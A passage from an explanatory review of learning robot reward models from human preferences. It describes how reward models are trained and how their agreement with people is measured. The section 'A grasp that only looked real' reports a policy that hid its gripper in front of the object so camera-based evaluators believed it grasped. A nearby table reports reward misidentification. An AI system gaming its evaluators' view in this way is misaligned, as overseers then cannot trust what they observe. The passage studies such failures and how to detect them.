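| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

When the gap is small, the surprising answer is believable and the correction hardly changes. As the gap grows, a careless click becomes the more likely explanation, so the answer has little effect on the model. This may also slow the correction of serious errors in the model, because an honest answer that contradicts a confident score looks just like a careless one.

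### Labels that the model makes for itself

Robots produce far more behavior than people can judge, so *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) has the reward model label some of the rest. It samples pairs of stored segments that nobody has compared, and the reward model predicts which one a person would prefer. If the predicted probability is above 99%, training uses the prediction as a label, called a pseudo-label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this requires a gap of at least 4.6 between the two segments' scores. For some tasks, *SURF* raises the threshold to 99.9%, which requires a gap of 6.9. Each training batch contains four times as many unlabeled pairs as labeled ones, though the threshold excludes some of the unlabeled pairs.

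Training on a label that the model already predicts with 99% confidence changes its scores very little. Cropping allows larger corrections because the model predicts the label from the full segments but trains on a shorter piece of each, for which its confidence may be lower. The two pieces must have the same length, because the model adds up scores over time, but they can start at different moments. Software crops human-labeled pairs in the same way.

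Cropping assumes that a person would give the same answer after seeing slightly less of each clip. That is reasonable for walking, but in manipulation the cropped part may contain the moment when the hand dropped the ball, which could change the person's answer.

Park and colleagues added both techniques to PEBBLE and tested them on simulated tasks with five runs each. On one difficult manipulation task, success reached nearly 100% with a few hundred comparisons, while PEBBLE alone reached about 50%. The labeler was a program that never made mistakes. A human labeler's wrong answer could lead the reward model to make confident wrong predictions, which would then become more training data. Pseudo-labels also contain no new human judgment, so they can't correct the reward model when the policy discovers behavior that the reward model confidently overrates.

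### A reward model that understands the name of a quality

Torne and colleagues base their reward model on a VLM with 4 billion parameters. It receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?", followed by images from two cameras at up to 20 moments spread through an attempt. The model scores each moment using only the images up to that point. Training compares two attempts by the sum of their scores for that quality.

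A reward model that takes images as input has information about the object and the table, which the 352 joint values used by Ding and colleagues don't include. The drawback is that a far larger network has to be trained with only a few hundred labeled pairs per task. Pretraining makes this workable. The researchers leave the part of the network that processes images unchanged and retrain the rest.

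Torne and colleagues keep the version of the model that best predicts the comparisons in a validation set. Because they use this set to select the model, the model's accuracy on it will look slightly better than it would on new comparisons. Checking the final model properly requires a third set that isn't used for training or selection.

### Old experience under a new reward

Retraining the reward model also changes the rewards for the robot's past attempts, which matters if the policy still trains on them. Ding and colleagues use PPO, an algorithm that trains on attempts by the current policy and then discards them, so every score comes from the current reward model. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms of the same type because these cope better with a changing reward. For the video games, they also began training the reward model before the policy, to reduce the risk that early scores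 from an untrained model would teach the policy something it could not unlearn.

Discarding attempts is wasteful, especially on a real robot, so Lee and colleagues use an algorithm that stores all the robot's experience and reuses it many times. Each stored step includes the reward it received at the time. Suppose the old model gave a bad catch a reward of 1.2 and the retrained model gives it 0.5. Without a correction, the stored data would contain both rewards for the same motion, and the policy would keep learning from the outdated one.

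The solution to outdated rewards is to relabel all the stored data with the new reward model. Lee and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged walker, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs, and found that relabeling improved performance significantly. They tested only one locomotion task with a synthetic labeler, so the size of the benefit in manipulation is unknown. But rewards become outdated whatever the robot's body, and relabeling requires no human time. Torne and colleagues also rescore their stored attempts in every round.

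### Adding the learned score to the task reward

The reward model of Ding and colleagues judges only whether a hand moves like a person's, so they add its score to the hand-written task reward. The simplest version would be

reward = task reward + α × learned score,

where α sets the weight. The trouble is that a single α means different things in different tasks. If α is 0.2 and a task pays 0.5 per step on average, the learned score can add or subtract up to 40% of that. If a task pays 50 per step, the learned score has almost no effect. They therefore multiply by c, the size of the task reward's running average:

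reward = task reward + α × c × learned score.

Multiplying the task reward by 10 now also multiplies c by 10. The whole sum grows tenfold and the best policy stays the same, so one value of α can work for every task.

The formula also shows how much task performance a policy might lose in exchange for better style. The learned score ranges from −1 to 1, so improving it can increase the total reward by at most 2 × α × c. In one experiment α was 0.2, so moving from the worst style to the best would add 0.4 × c, enough to offset a loss of up to 40% of the policy's average task reward. Most improvements in style are smaller and offset smaller losses, but even a low α doesn't guarantee that training will favor task performance over style.

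Because c follows the running average, style counts for little while a policy is bad at the task and more as it improves. But c is an average over time, so the learned score gets the same weight at every moment. After the robot drops the object, the task reward may fall to almost nothing, but the hand can still earn reward for a graceful pose.

Ding and colleagues compared this scaling with a fixed c of 1 and tried different values of α on three tasks. The adaptive version with a small α usually gave higher success rates, and its learned scores were still relatively high.

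### What happened without the task reward

Developers of chatbots commonly use a different objective, which has no task reward. It maximizes the learned score and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original policy. At each step, the policy receives

learned score − β × log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability density that the new policy gives to the action it took, π₀(a|s) is the density under the original policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The original policy can already do the task, so one might hope that staying close to it would preserve the skill.

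Ding and colleagues tried this objective on HandOver and two catching tasks with β set to 20. The learned scores rose higher than with the combined reward, but the task reward was very small and never recovered. Larger values of β gave similar results.

They explain that the two goals differ. A chatbot's reward model scores the whole answer, including whether it does what the user asked. A reward model whose only input is the finger joints gives the same score to a graceful catch and to a graceful movement that misses the ball. Task success then depends entirely on the penalty, which treats a harmless change in action the same as one that opens the hand too early.

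Christiano and colleagues trained policies on learned scores alone and avoided this problem because their labelers judged the task itself. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they performed slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behavior that usually leads to success. But training was less stable, and results varied more between runs.

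The failure of such a strong penalty is still surprising. Better style can gain a policy at most 2 points per step, so with β at 20, a policy that scores higher than the original can have an average log ratio of at most 0.1 per step. For a typical policy that adds random noise to its commands, this is like shifting a single command by less than half the noise's usual size. Perhaps throwing and catching are so delicate that small, persistent shifts ruin them. Or perhaps training never got close to the best policy for this objective, and a better algorithm might have kept more of the skill. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

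### The cost in completed tasks

Keeping the task reward limited the drop in task success but did not prevent it. Ding and colleagues report that average success across the 17 training tasks fell from 0.55 with the original policies to 0.47 with the learned reward. They see this as an expected trade-off, since the policies now have to satisfy a second goal.

ShadowHand, a task that uses a single hand, accounts for about two fifths of the drop. Its success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.40. But the paper gives the first figure as 0.98 ± 0.94, and a success rate can't have a spread that large. If ten rates between 0 and 1 average 0.98, their standard deviation is at most about 0.15. The spread may be a misprint, or the figure may measure something other than the share of successful attempts. Without this task, the average falls from about 0.53 to 0.48.

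Of the other 16 tasks, success fell on 10, rose on four and stayed the same on two. It fell most on grasping an object and putting it in place, from 0.82 to 0.61, and on opening a door inward, from 0.21 to 0.03. It rose most on Pen, where the hands pull the cap off a pen, from 0.66 to 0.78. Results on individual tasks are noisy, with standard deviations across the ten policies often between 0.2 and 0.4. The average loss of 5 points has a standard error of about 2 across the 16 tasks, so it is probably real but fairly small. On four tasks that the reward model was not trained on, average success barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47.

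The learned reward lowered task success far less than the hand-written penalties on torque and energy use did. Average success on the same four tasks was 69% with the learned reward and 45% with the penalties. With the learned reward, the hands still twisted off the bottle cap in 58% of attempts.

### Asking a policy for high scores

Reinforcement learning searches for the behavior that scores highest, including behavior absent from the reward model's training data. Torne and colleagues avoid this search by training their policy only to imitate stored attempts. They then get good behavior by requesting high scores from the policy.

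The software standardizes the scores on each quality by subtracting the average over all stored attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. It then rounds the result to one decimal place and writes it into the text prompt. A prompt for the toast task might include "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: -2.1", which describes an attempt that was a little faster than average and much less hygienic.

Standardizing the scores makes it easier to choose which score to request from the policy. Raw scores have no upper limit, and the policy's behavior would be unpredictable if the requested score were far above any in the data. A standardized score of 2.0 is two standard deviations above average, which some stored attempts have usually reached. The scale also changes between rounds, so as the stored attempts improve, a request for 2.0 corresponds to better behavior.

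An error in the reward model does less damage here. If the model overrates a bad catch, the policy will imitate stored examples of that catch when conditioned on a high score, but it won't search for more extreme versions of it. The drawback is that the policy depends on what is in the data. It can combine qualities from different attempts, as in the simulated task where it learned to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg, but it doesn't search for entirely new ways to move.

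Torne and colleagues compared this approach with weighted imitation, using a reward model trained in the same way. Weighted imitation makes attempts with a higher average score count more in training, instead of giving the policy the scores. In simulation, it succeeded 18% of the time at placing two objects in order, compared with 84% for the policy that received scores. Even the policies that received a single overall score did far better than weighted imitation, so on this task giving the policy the scores mattered much more than splitting them into separate qualities.

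The difference was also large when Torne and colleagues changed the goal, testing the policies trained for the right-hand peg on the left-hand one without retraining them. The policy that received several scores succeeded every time. Weighted imitation succeeded in 9% of attempts, because its weights had already fixed which behavior it learned. They ran this comparison only in simulation, with small networks trained from scratch.

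### Peeling fruit and vegetables with a real knife

Weighted imitation did much better in *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), where it made only small corrections to a policy that already worked. A robot arm peels cucumbers, apples and potatoes with a knife. Success is a matter of degree, because a good peel is long, thin and even. A person first steered the arm through 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, and a base policy learned to imitate these strokes from camera images and force readings.

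One expert then rated the strokes instead of comparing them. The expert put the thickness of the peel into one of six categories, twice for every second of the stroke, and gave the whole stroke a score from 0 to 9. A table converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1. For apples, unless the thickness rating is close to zero, the reward at each moment is

0.85 × thickness rating + 0.15 × overall rating.

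A moment of ideal thickness, rated 1, in a stroke rated 0.6 overall therefore earns 0.94. For potatoes the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

The reward model learns to predict the expert's rating from the robot's action and the base policy's internal summary of the images and forces. Its loss is the squared error, since the labels are ratings. Lin and colleagues held out 20% of the strokes, and the model ranked more than 90% of the held-out pairs in the same order as the expert. They split the data by whole strokes so that overlapping windows from one stroke couldn't end up in both the training and held-out sets. But because the ratings came from only one expert, this accuracy doesn't show whether other people would agree with them.

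To improve the policy, they freeze the base policy and train a second, smaller network to add a correction to each of its actions:

final action = base action + correction.

The correction network trains on the original demonstrations. At each moment, its target is the difference between the person's action and the one the base policy would have taken. Each moment's weight is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β here controls how much the training favors high-reward moments. If β were 2, a moment with a reward of 1 would count about four times as much as one with a reward of 0.3. A penalty also keeps the corrections small.

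The table shows results from five real trials per method on each food. Scores use the same 0-to-9 scale, and a peel counts as a success if it scores above 3.

| Method | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Base policy plus weighted correction | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Correction using thickness ratings only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
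| Correction using overall ratings only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Correction using only the best-scoring moments | 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Retraining the base policy itself | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0% | 0.4 | 0% | 0.0 |

The success rate on apples rose from 60% to 100%, but with five trials that is only two more successes, which could easily be chance. The higher average score is better evidence that the corrections helped. Training from scratch failed on both foods, and retraining the base policy itself made it fail on apples. These failures are clearer results, since a difference between five successes and none is unlikely to be chance. Lin and colleagues think the correction method works because the base policy can already keep the knife in contact with the surface, while the alternatives have to learn this again from little data.

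The frozen policy protects the robot's existing skill, much as the task reward does for Ding and colleagues. It seems more reliable than the penalty that failed on the simulated hands, but the tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The peeling method also gives the robot less opportunity to exploit the reward model, because the robot never searches for higher-scoring actions and the corrections only imitate what a person did.

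The researchers chose the conversion tables and weights by hand for each food, so part of the reward is still hand-written. They also ran only one round and did not send the robot's own peels back to the expert for rating, so the corrections could not account for mistakes that appeared only after training.

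## Measuring agreement between the reward model and people

A reward model that predicts people's choices well may still train policies that people dislike. Measuring agreement therefore involves three questions, each with its own measure.

| Question | What researchers compare | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model predict answers it wasn't trained on? | Its scores and people's answers on held-out pairs | Pair accuracy and calibration |
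| Does it rank whole policies as people do? | Each policy's average score and its human preference score | Rank correlation |
| Do people prefer the policies trained on it? | Videos of policies trained with and without the model | Win rate |

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for judging robot behavior and found that papers rarely report both a method's agreement rate and how much it improves the trained policy.

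### Predicting held-out answers

Pair accuracy is the simplest measure:

pair accuracy = held-out pairs that the model ranks as the person did / held-out pairs in which the person chose a side.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested how often three general-purpose reward models picked the better of two attempts in videos of real robots. Human evaluators had scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the one with the higher score counted as better. The models were right 72% to 77% of the time when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time when it used tools, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one of Tian, Wu and Bajcsy's own videos, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl it was supposed to avoid. All three models' scores kept rising through the collision.

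The measure counts every pair equally, whether the two human scores differ by 1 point or by 100, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports that its model ranked 417 of 433 held-out pairs (96%) correctly, but these pairs were easy to rank because each contained one successful attempt and one failure. A model could do this well and still be unable to tell a graceful success from a clumsy one.

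That model takes both videos at once, so it could favor whichever comes first. The researchers checked for this by testing every pair again in the opposite order. Models that score each attempt separately, like the one Ding and colleagues trained, can't have this bias.

Accuracy also needs a margin of error. If a model gets 80 of 100 independent pairs right, the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points either side. With 50 pairs at the same accuracy, it extends about 11 points. If researchers hold out a tenth of a round of 1,000 comparisons and half the answers are "Not Sure", they have about 50 usable pairs, which is too few to distinguish a model that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 85%. The true margin is wider if the same attempt appears in several pairs, because one odd attempt can then cause several errors. *Event2Reward* allows for this by resampling whole trajectories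 to calculate its intervals.

Pair accuracy doesn't account for the model's confidence. Calibration measures whether the model's probabilities match how often people make each choice. If a model is well calibrated, people choose the predicted attempt in about 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 70% chance. Researchers can check this by grouping held-out pairs by predicted probability, or by calculating the cross-entropy loss on them, which is 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%.

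Suppose the score gap is 0.8 in every pair and people choose the higher-scoring attempt 69% of the time. The model also predicts 69%, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its loss is 0.62. If all its scores double, the gap becomes 1.6 and the predicted probability rises to 83%. Its accuracy is still 69%, but its loss rises to 0.68, hardly better than guessing. This scale error affects training unless software normalizes the scores first.

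Calibration is harder to define when a model scores short windows but people judge whole attempts. Suppose two attempts of 143 windows each differ by an average of 0.05 per window. Averaging the scores gives a gap of 0.05 and a 51% probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring attempt, while adding them gives a gap of about 7 and a probability of 99.9%. Both methods rank the attempts the same way, so pair accuracy can't be used to determine which probability is more accurate. Researchers can adjust the scale by multiplying all the gaps by one number, chosen to minimize the loss on a validation set.

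### The limit set by noisy labels

No model can match every answer if people make mistakes or change their minds. Suppose each labeler gives the right answer with probability p, makes errors independently of the others, and finds every pair equally hard. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If two equally accurate labelers make errors independently and agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. A perfect model would then match a single labeler's answers about 84% of the time. A model that matched 75% of the answers would be right about 87% of the time if its errors were independent of the labelers' errors.

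In practice, some pairs are much harder than others, which lowers the limit on how often a model can match a labeler's answers. Suppose 46% of pairs are so obvious that everyone answers correctly, and people guess on the other 54%. Two labelers still agree 73% of the time, since they agree on all the obvious pairs and half of the rest. But even a perfect model matches only 73% of the answers. If labelers make errors independently, an agreement rate of 73% could mean a limit anywhere from 73% to 84%.

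Asking several people about each test pair raises the limit. If each of five labelers is right 84% of the time, with independent errors, their majority is right about 97% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct errors the labelers share. A model can learn a shared error from the training answers and then get credit for repeating it on the test.

Wan and colleagues found that papers report the agreement rate far more often than the error rate of the human reference. Without that error rate, low accuracy is hard to interpret. For example, Tian and colleagues' tool-use results could reflect poor reward models, inconsistent evaluators, or both, though the models clearly caused the collision with the bowl.

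### Whether people prefer the trained policies

To measure a win rate, researchers show people pairs of videos, one from a policy trained with the reward model and one from a policy trained without it. The labels should hide which is which, and each policy should appear on the left and right equally often. The reward model isn't used in the comparison, so its errors can't distort the result directly.

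Suppose people compare 100 pairs. They prefer policy A in 36, prefer policy B in 13, and are not sure about 51. These are close to the shares that Ding and colleagues measured after their last round. The human preference score is

preference score = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons.

The score is 23 / 100 = 0.23 if the denominator includes all 100 pairs, and 23 / 49 = 0.47 if it includes only the 49 decided pairs. The win rate for A also rises, from 36% to 73%. Both versions are legitimate, but a reader who doesn't know which one a paper used can misjudge the result by a factor of about two.

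The paper by Ding and colleagues can cause this confusion. They write that the score leaves out "Not Sure" answers, which suggests the smaller denominator, but their headline improvement of 22.3% is the difference between the two shares of all trials.

The 0.47 measures how strongly people favor A when they see a difference, while the 0.23 also depends on how often they see one. If A had won 73 pairs and lost 27, with none undecided, the score would be 0.46 in both versions, and the improvement would be much easier to notice. The clearest report gives the numbers of wins, losses and undecided pairs.

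A sign test checks whether chance could explain the result. It drops the undecided pairs and asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 36 to 13. The expected number of wins is 24.5, with a standard deviation of √49 / 2 = 3.5, so

z = (36 − 24.5) / 3.5 ≈ 3.3.

A fair coin would give a split this uneven, in either direction, only once or twice in a thousand tries, so people who choose a side probably favor A. How much is less certain, since the 95% interval for the score of 0.23 runs from about 0.10 to 0.36.

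The test assumes that the 100 answers are independent. If all the videos of A come from one unusually good training run, the answers show that people like that run, but not that the training method usually produces good policies. Researchers should spread the videos over several runs and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between runs.

### Ranking whole policies

A reward model can also rank policies. Researchers average its scores over many attempts by each policy, then have people compare attempts by different policies to give each one a human preference score. A rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are. Kendall's tau, a common choice, is

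tau = (pairs of policies in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs of policies.

Kendall's tau is 1 when the reward model and people rank the policies identically, −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Ten policies form 45 pairs. If the model and people agree on the order of 36 pairs and disagree on 9, tau is (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6. With only ten policies, unrelated rankings would give values that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a tau of 0.3 would be weak evidence of agreement.

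Averaging makes this test easier than predicting single comparisons. Suppose that, given one attempt from each of two policies, the model scores the better policy's attempt higher only 60% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, averaging over 25 independent attempts per policy puts the better policy ahead about 90% of the time. But averaging reduces only random errors. If the model always overrates a certain grip, the policy that uses it will still rank too high.

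Before using the reward model to fine-tune the policies, Ding and colleagues checked whether its scores agreed with human preferences. They took ten sets of policies from different random seeds and collected 25 trajectories from each. For two tasks, they plotted each set's average score from the model and its human preference score, which they obtained by showing people randomly paired trajectories from different sets. They describe the plots as consistent, with slight differences for some sets, but give no correlation coefficient.

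The plots suggest that the model learned something about what these labelers liked. They don't show how well the model predicts a single answer, or whether the comparisons were separate from its training data. The model scored the whole dataset while people saw only a random sample, so some of the differences could come from the sampling.

The choice of tasks is also a problem. The paper says that the researchers discarded some tasks, such as SwingCup, because these may not show this consistency, but elsewhere it says that they dropped SwingCup because the policies could hardly complete it. If consistency did influence which tasks they kept, those tasks would show more agreement than a fresh selection would. The researchers also ran the check before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the reward model scores the resulting policies correctly.

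A stronger test would calculate tau for each task, using comparisons kept out of training, and repeat this after fine-tuning. It would probably need more answers than Ding and colleagues collected. If about half the answers were "Not Sure", each round gave only about 30 comparisons per task with a clear preference, so most of the 45 pairs of policy sets would have had at most one.

Some papers report value-order correlation, which measures whether a model's scores rise steadily over the frames of a successful video and doesn't involve people's preferences. Liang and colleagues compared it with Kendall's tau, which they used to measure how well the model ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts. A version trained only to predict progress had a value-order correlation of 0.93 but a tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons and failed attempts to the training raised tau to 0.64, while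 value-order correlation barely changed, at 0.94.

Newer models score close to the maximum on frame order. *FLORA* (2026) reports 98.9 out of 100 on familiar kinds of data for both its own reward model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both scored lower when ranking attempts in unfamiliar settings, with GPT-6 Astra at 82.3 and the paper's specialized model at 72.0. The paper warns that a good frame-order score on successful attempts doesn't show that a model can detect failures.

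### Comparing reward functions directly

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares two reward functions without training a policy or asking people anything. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy.

The first step removes bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is

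C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions. In HandOver, a bonus for bringing the object near the second hand raises R(s, a, s′) but lowers the average reward for leaving s′, and the two changes cancel.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and converts it to a distance:

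EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 when the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. A correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.32. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return a policy can lose from being trained on the wrong reward, even if the environment changes. The limit is proportional to 16K / (1 − γ) times the distance, where K is large if the chosen moves include few of the moves the trained policies make. With the discount of 0.96 that Ding and colleagues used, this factor is 400K, so only a tiny distance gives a useful guarantee.

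The main obstacle to using EPIC is that it needs the true reward, or something close to it, as the second function, and nobody has a formula for the true reward for human-like finger motion. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC on tasks with a known goal, where the true reward is high in the goal state and low elsewhere.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Researchers can train a proxy on a very large set of human answers and measure the distance to it. They can also compare many learned models and trust the largest group of similar ones, since several methods arrived at the same result. But agreement between models is weak evidence when they all learned from the same five people watching from the same camera angle.

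EPIC also has a practical problem when the reward model is a neural network. It averages scores over randomly paired states, including pairs that would require physically impossible movements. A network trained on real motion can give almost any score to these movements, and those scores affect the distance.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient replaces the true reward with people's rankings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

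coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

In their example, a car earns a reward of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked, and −50 for crashing. A plan with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 4, more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function and such a person disagree on that pair and agree on the other five pairs that these four options form, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

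Ties can change the result a lot. Suppose a person chooses a side in 49 of 100 pairs and calls the other 51 equal, and the reward model ranks 40 of the 49 correctly, for a pair accuracy of 82%. The model's scores almost never tie, so the coefficient is 31 / √(49 × 100) = 0.44. Even a model that ranked all 49 correctly would score only 0.70. A "not sure" answer may not mean that the two attempts are equal, so researchers should also report the coefficient without those pairs. In this example, it is 0.63.

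The coefficient works when no true reward is known, but it describes only the trajectories that people ranked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behavior. In a small grid game, 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200. A racing game needed more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 comparisons to test how well the coefficient predicted which trained drivers people would prefer. The coefficient was reliable only above a certain number of comparisons, and the paper's main experiments had probably collected too few, with 10 comparisons in each of at most four rounds.

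Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft, using comparisons that one of the researchers had made. The six who saw the coefficient as they worked produced final policies that landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that the coefficient can be useful. The paper also turns a smooth version of the coefficient into a training loss. A reward model trained this way needs to be tested on new comparisons, because the training is designed to raise the coefficient on the comparisons it uses.

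### Equal accuracy, different behavior

Suppose there are four ways to catch the object in HandOver, and people rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. One reward model ranks them B, A, C, D, and another ranks them A, B, D, C. Each gets five of the six pairs right, so both have a pair accuracy of 83% and a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.67. But a policy that maximizes the first model's score learns catch B, while one that maximizes the second's learns catch A. Both metrics count the two mistakes equally, even though the one at the top of the ranking changes the trained behavior and the one at the bottom may never affect it.

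The consequences can be much worse when the highest-scoring behavior is missing from the test. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A synthetic labeler judged the comparisons, and the trajectories came from a good policy with varying amounts of random noise added. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

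| Task | Pair accuracy on held-out data | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded motions approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon in that direction was good, but not that the spoon should stop at the mouth, so the policy learned to push it toward the head and even behind it. The held-out pairs came from the same recordings, so they rarely tested for this mistake.

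Tien and colleagues also checked whether the training algorithm was at fault. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the failing policy trained on it than to the successful policy (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task). The algorithm had optimized the learned reward, so the fault was in the reward model.

Research on language models has found a similar gap, though the results are more mixed. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the trained policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model could choose the best of several finished answers. This is easier than guiding training, because the reward model only has to judge what an existing policy produces. In training, the results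 also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

The choice of test pairs explains part of the gap. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when the test pairs differ from what the current policy produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set with accuracy on an outside benchmark. Benchmark accuracy was a far worse predictor of which reward model would train the better policy, and even correlated negatively with the outcome.

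There is some evidence that robot reward models with better offline scores train better policies. *RoboReward* (2026) reports this in simulation and on real robots. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern on two simulated tasks when they compared versions of their own model. On a real arm, their full model raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for a competing reward model that had lower ranking scores. These comparisons involve fairly large differences in offline quality, so they don't show that a model with 85% pair accuracy will train a better policy than one with 83%.

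Wan and colleagues write that nobody has yet measured on robots how far a policy can train against a learned reward before the reward stops reflecting how well the policy performs the task. The experiments by Tien and colleagues come close to this, but they evaluate the final policies and don't measure when training went wrong.

Researchers should test the reward model on pairs from the newest policies, including policies that have just trained on it, and look at its scores and the win rate together. If the score rises but people don't prefer the new policy, the model is probably overrating something the policy does. If the score doesn't rise, the training algorithm may have failed, so a poor win rate is little evidence against the reward model.

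A good win rate doesn't prove that the reward model is right. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a model that ranks them A, C, B. The robot behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A, but if something blocks A, it goes to C, the worst option.

### A grasp that only looked real

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People evaluated it from video, and the policy learned to place the gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. People couldn't judge depth well enough from that angle to notice.

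All three measures could give excellent results here. The reward model would correctly predict that people prefer the fake grasp to an obvious miss. It would rank policies that fake the grasp well above clumsier ones, as people do. And people would prefer the trained policy to the original. The model's predictions match their judgments of the video, but they wanted the robot to hold the object.

More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. A larger test set or new labelers would not reveal it if everyone watched the same video. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera might also have worked.

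Researchers can catch such errors by checking the outcome without relying on the labelers' view. In a simulator, they can record whether the object rises with the gripper, and on a real arm, they can lift the gripper and see whether the object comes with it. Style is harder to check because no sensor measures whether a motion looks human, but evaluators can at least watch from an angle the labelers never saw. Ding and colleagues used the same five people and the same interface for training and evaluation, so faults hidden from the labelers' view could have affected their win rate.

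## How agreement changes from round to round

Ding and colleagues tested their simulated hands after the first and fourth rounds. In each trial, a labeler watched two videos, one from a policy fine-tuned with the reward model and one from an original policy trained without it, and chose the more human-like motion. Each row of the table covers 500 trials across the 17 training tasks.

| Round | Preferred the fine-tuned policy | Preferred the original policy | Not sure | Fine-tuned policy's share of decided trials |
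|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 53% |
| Fourth | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 73% |

A sign test gives a z of about 0.9 for the first round, so chance could easily explain the small lead. For the fourth round, z is about 7, which chance would almost never produce if the trials were independent. The growth between the two rounds also looks real on that assumption, since the preference score, counting undecided trials, rose from 0.03 to 0.22, or about 4.5 standard errors.

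The share of undecided trials hardly changed, and even after four rounds people saw no clear difference in half the pairs. The share of trials in which people preferred the fine-tuned policy rose by 10.6 percentage points, while the share in which they preferred the original fell by 8.8. Fine-tuning therefore made people more likely to prefer the fine-tuned policy when they saw a difference, but it did not make differences easier to see.

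### What five labelers can show

The trials were not independent. If the five labelers shared the work evenly, each person's taste affected about 100 judgments per round. Trials on the same task also tend to have similar results. Still, chance could explain the fourth-round result only if the 500 trials contained no more information than about 38 independent ones. The growth since the first round is less certain, because chance could explain it if each set of 500 trials were worth about 90 independent ones.

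Counting each task as a single observation avoids treating results from the same task as independent. The fine-tuned policies led on 7 of the 17 tasks after the first round. After the fourth, they led on 15 and tied on one. If the two kinds of policy were equally good, a result as lopsided as the fourth round's would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

The dependence on particular people is harder to remove. If each labeler counts as one observation, even a unanimous verdict from five people would occur by chance once in 16 tries. The same people had also provided the reward model's training data, about 800 comparisons each over four rounds, so the results show that they liked policies trained to suit their own taste. Other people might agree, but the experiment didn't include any.

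### More rounds or just more labels

By the fourth round, the policies had also received more training, and the reward model had more labels. Because no comparison group received all 4,000 labels at once, the gain can't be credited to repetition alone. Ding and colleagues give no preference results for the second and third rounds, so the gain may have leveled off early or still been growing.

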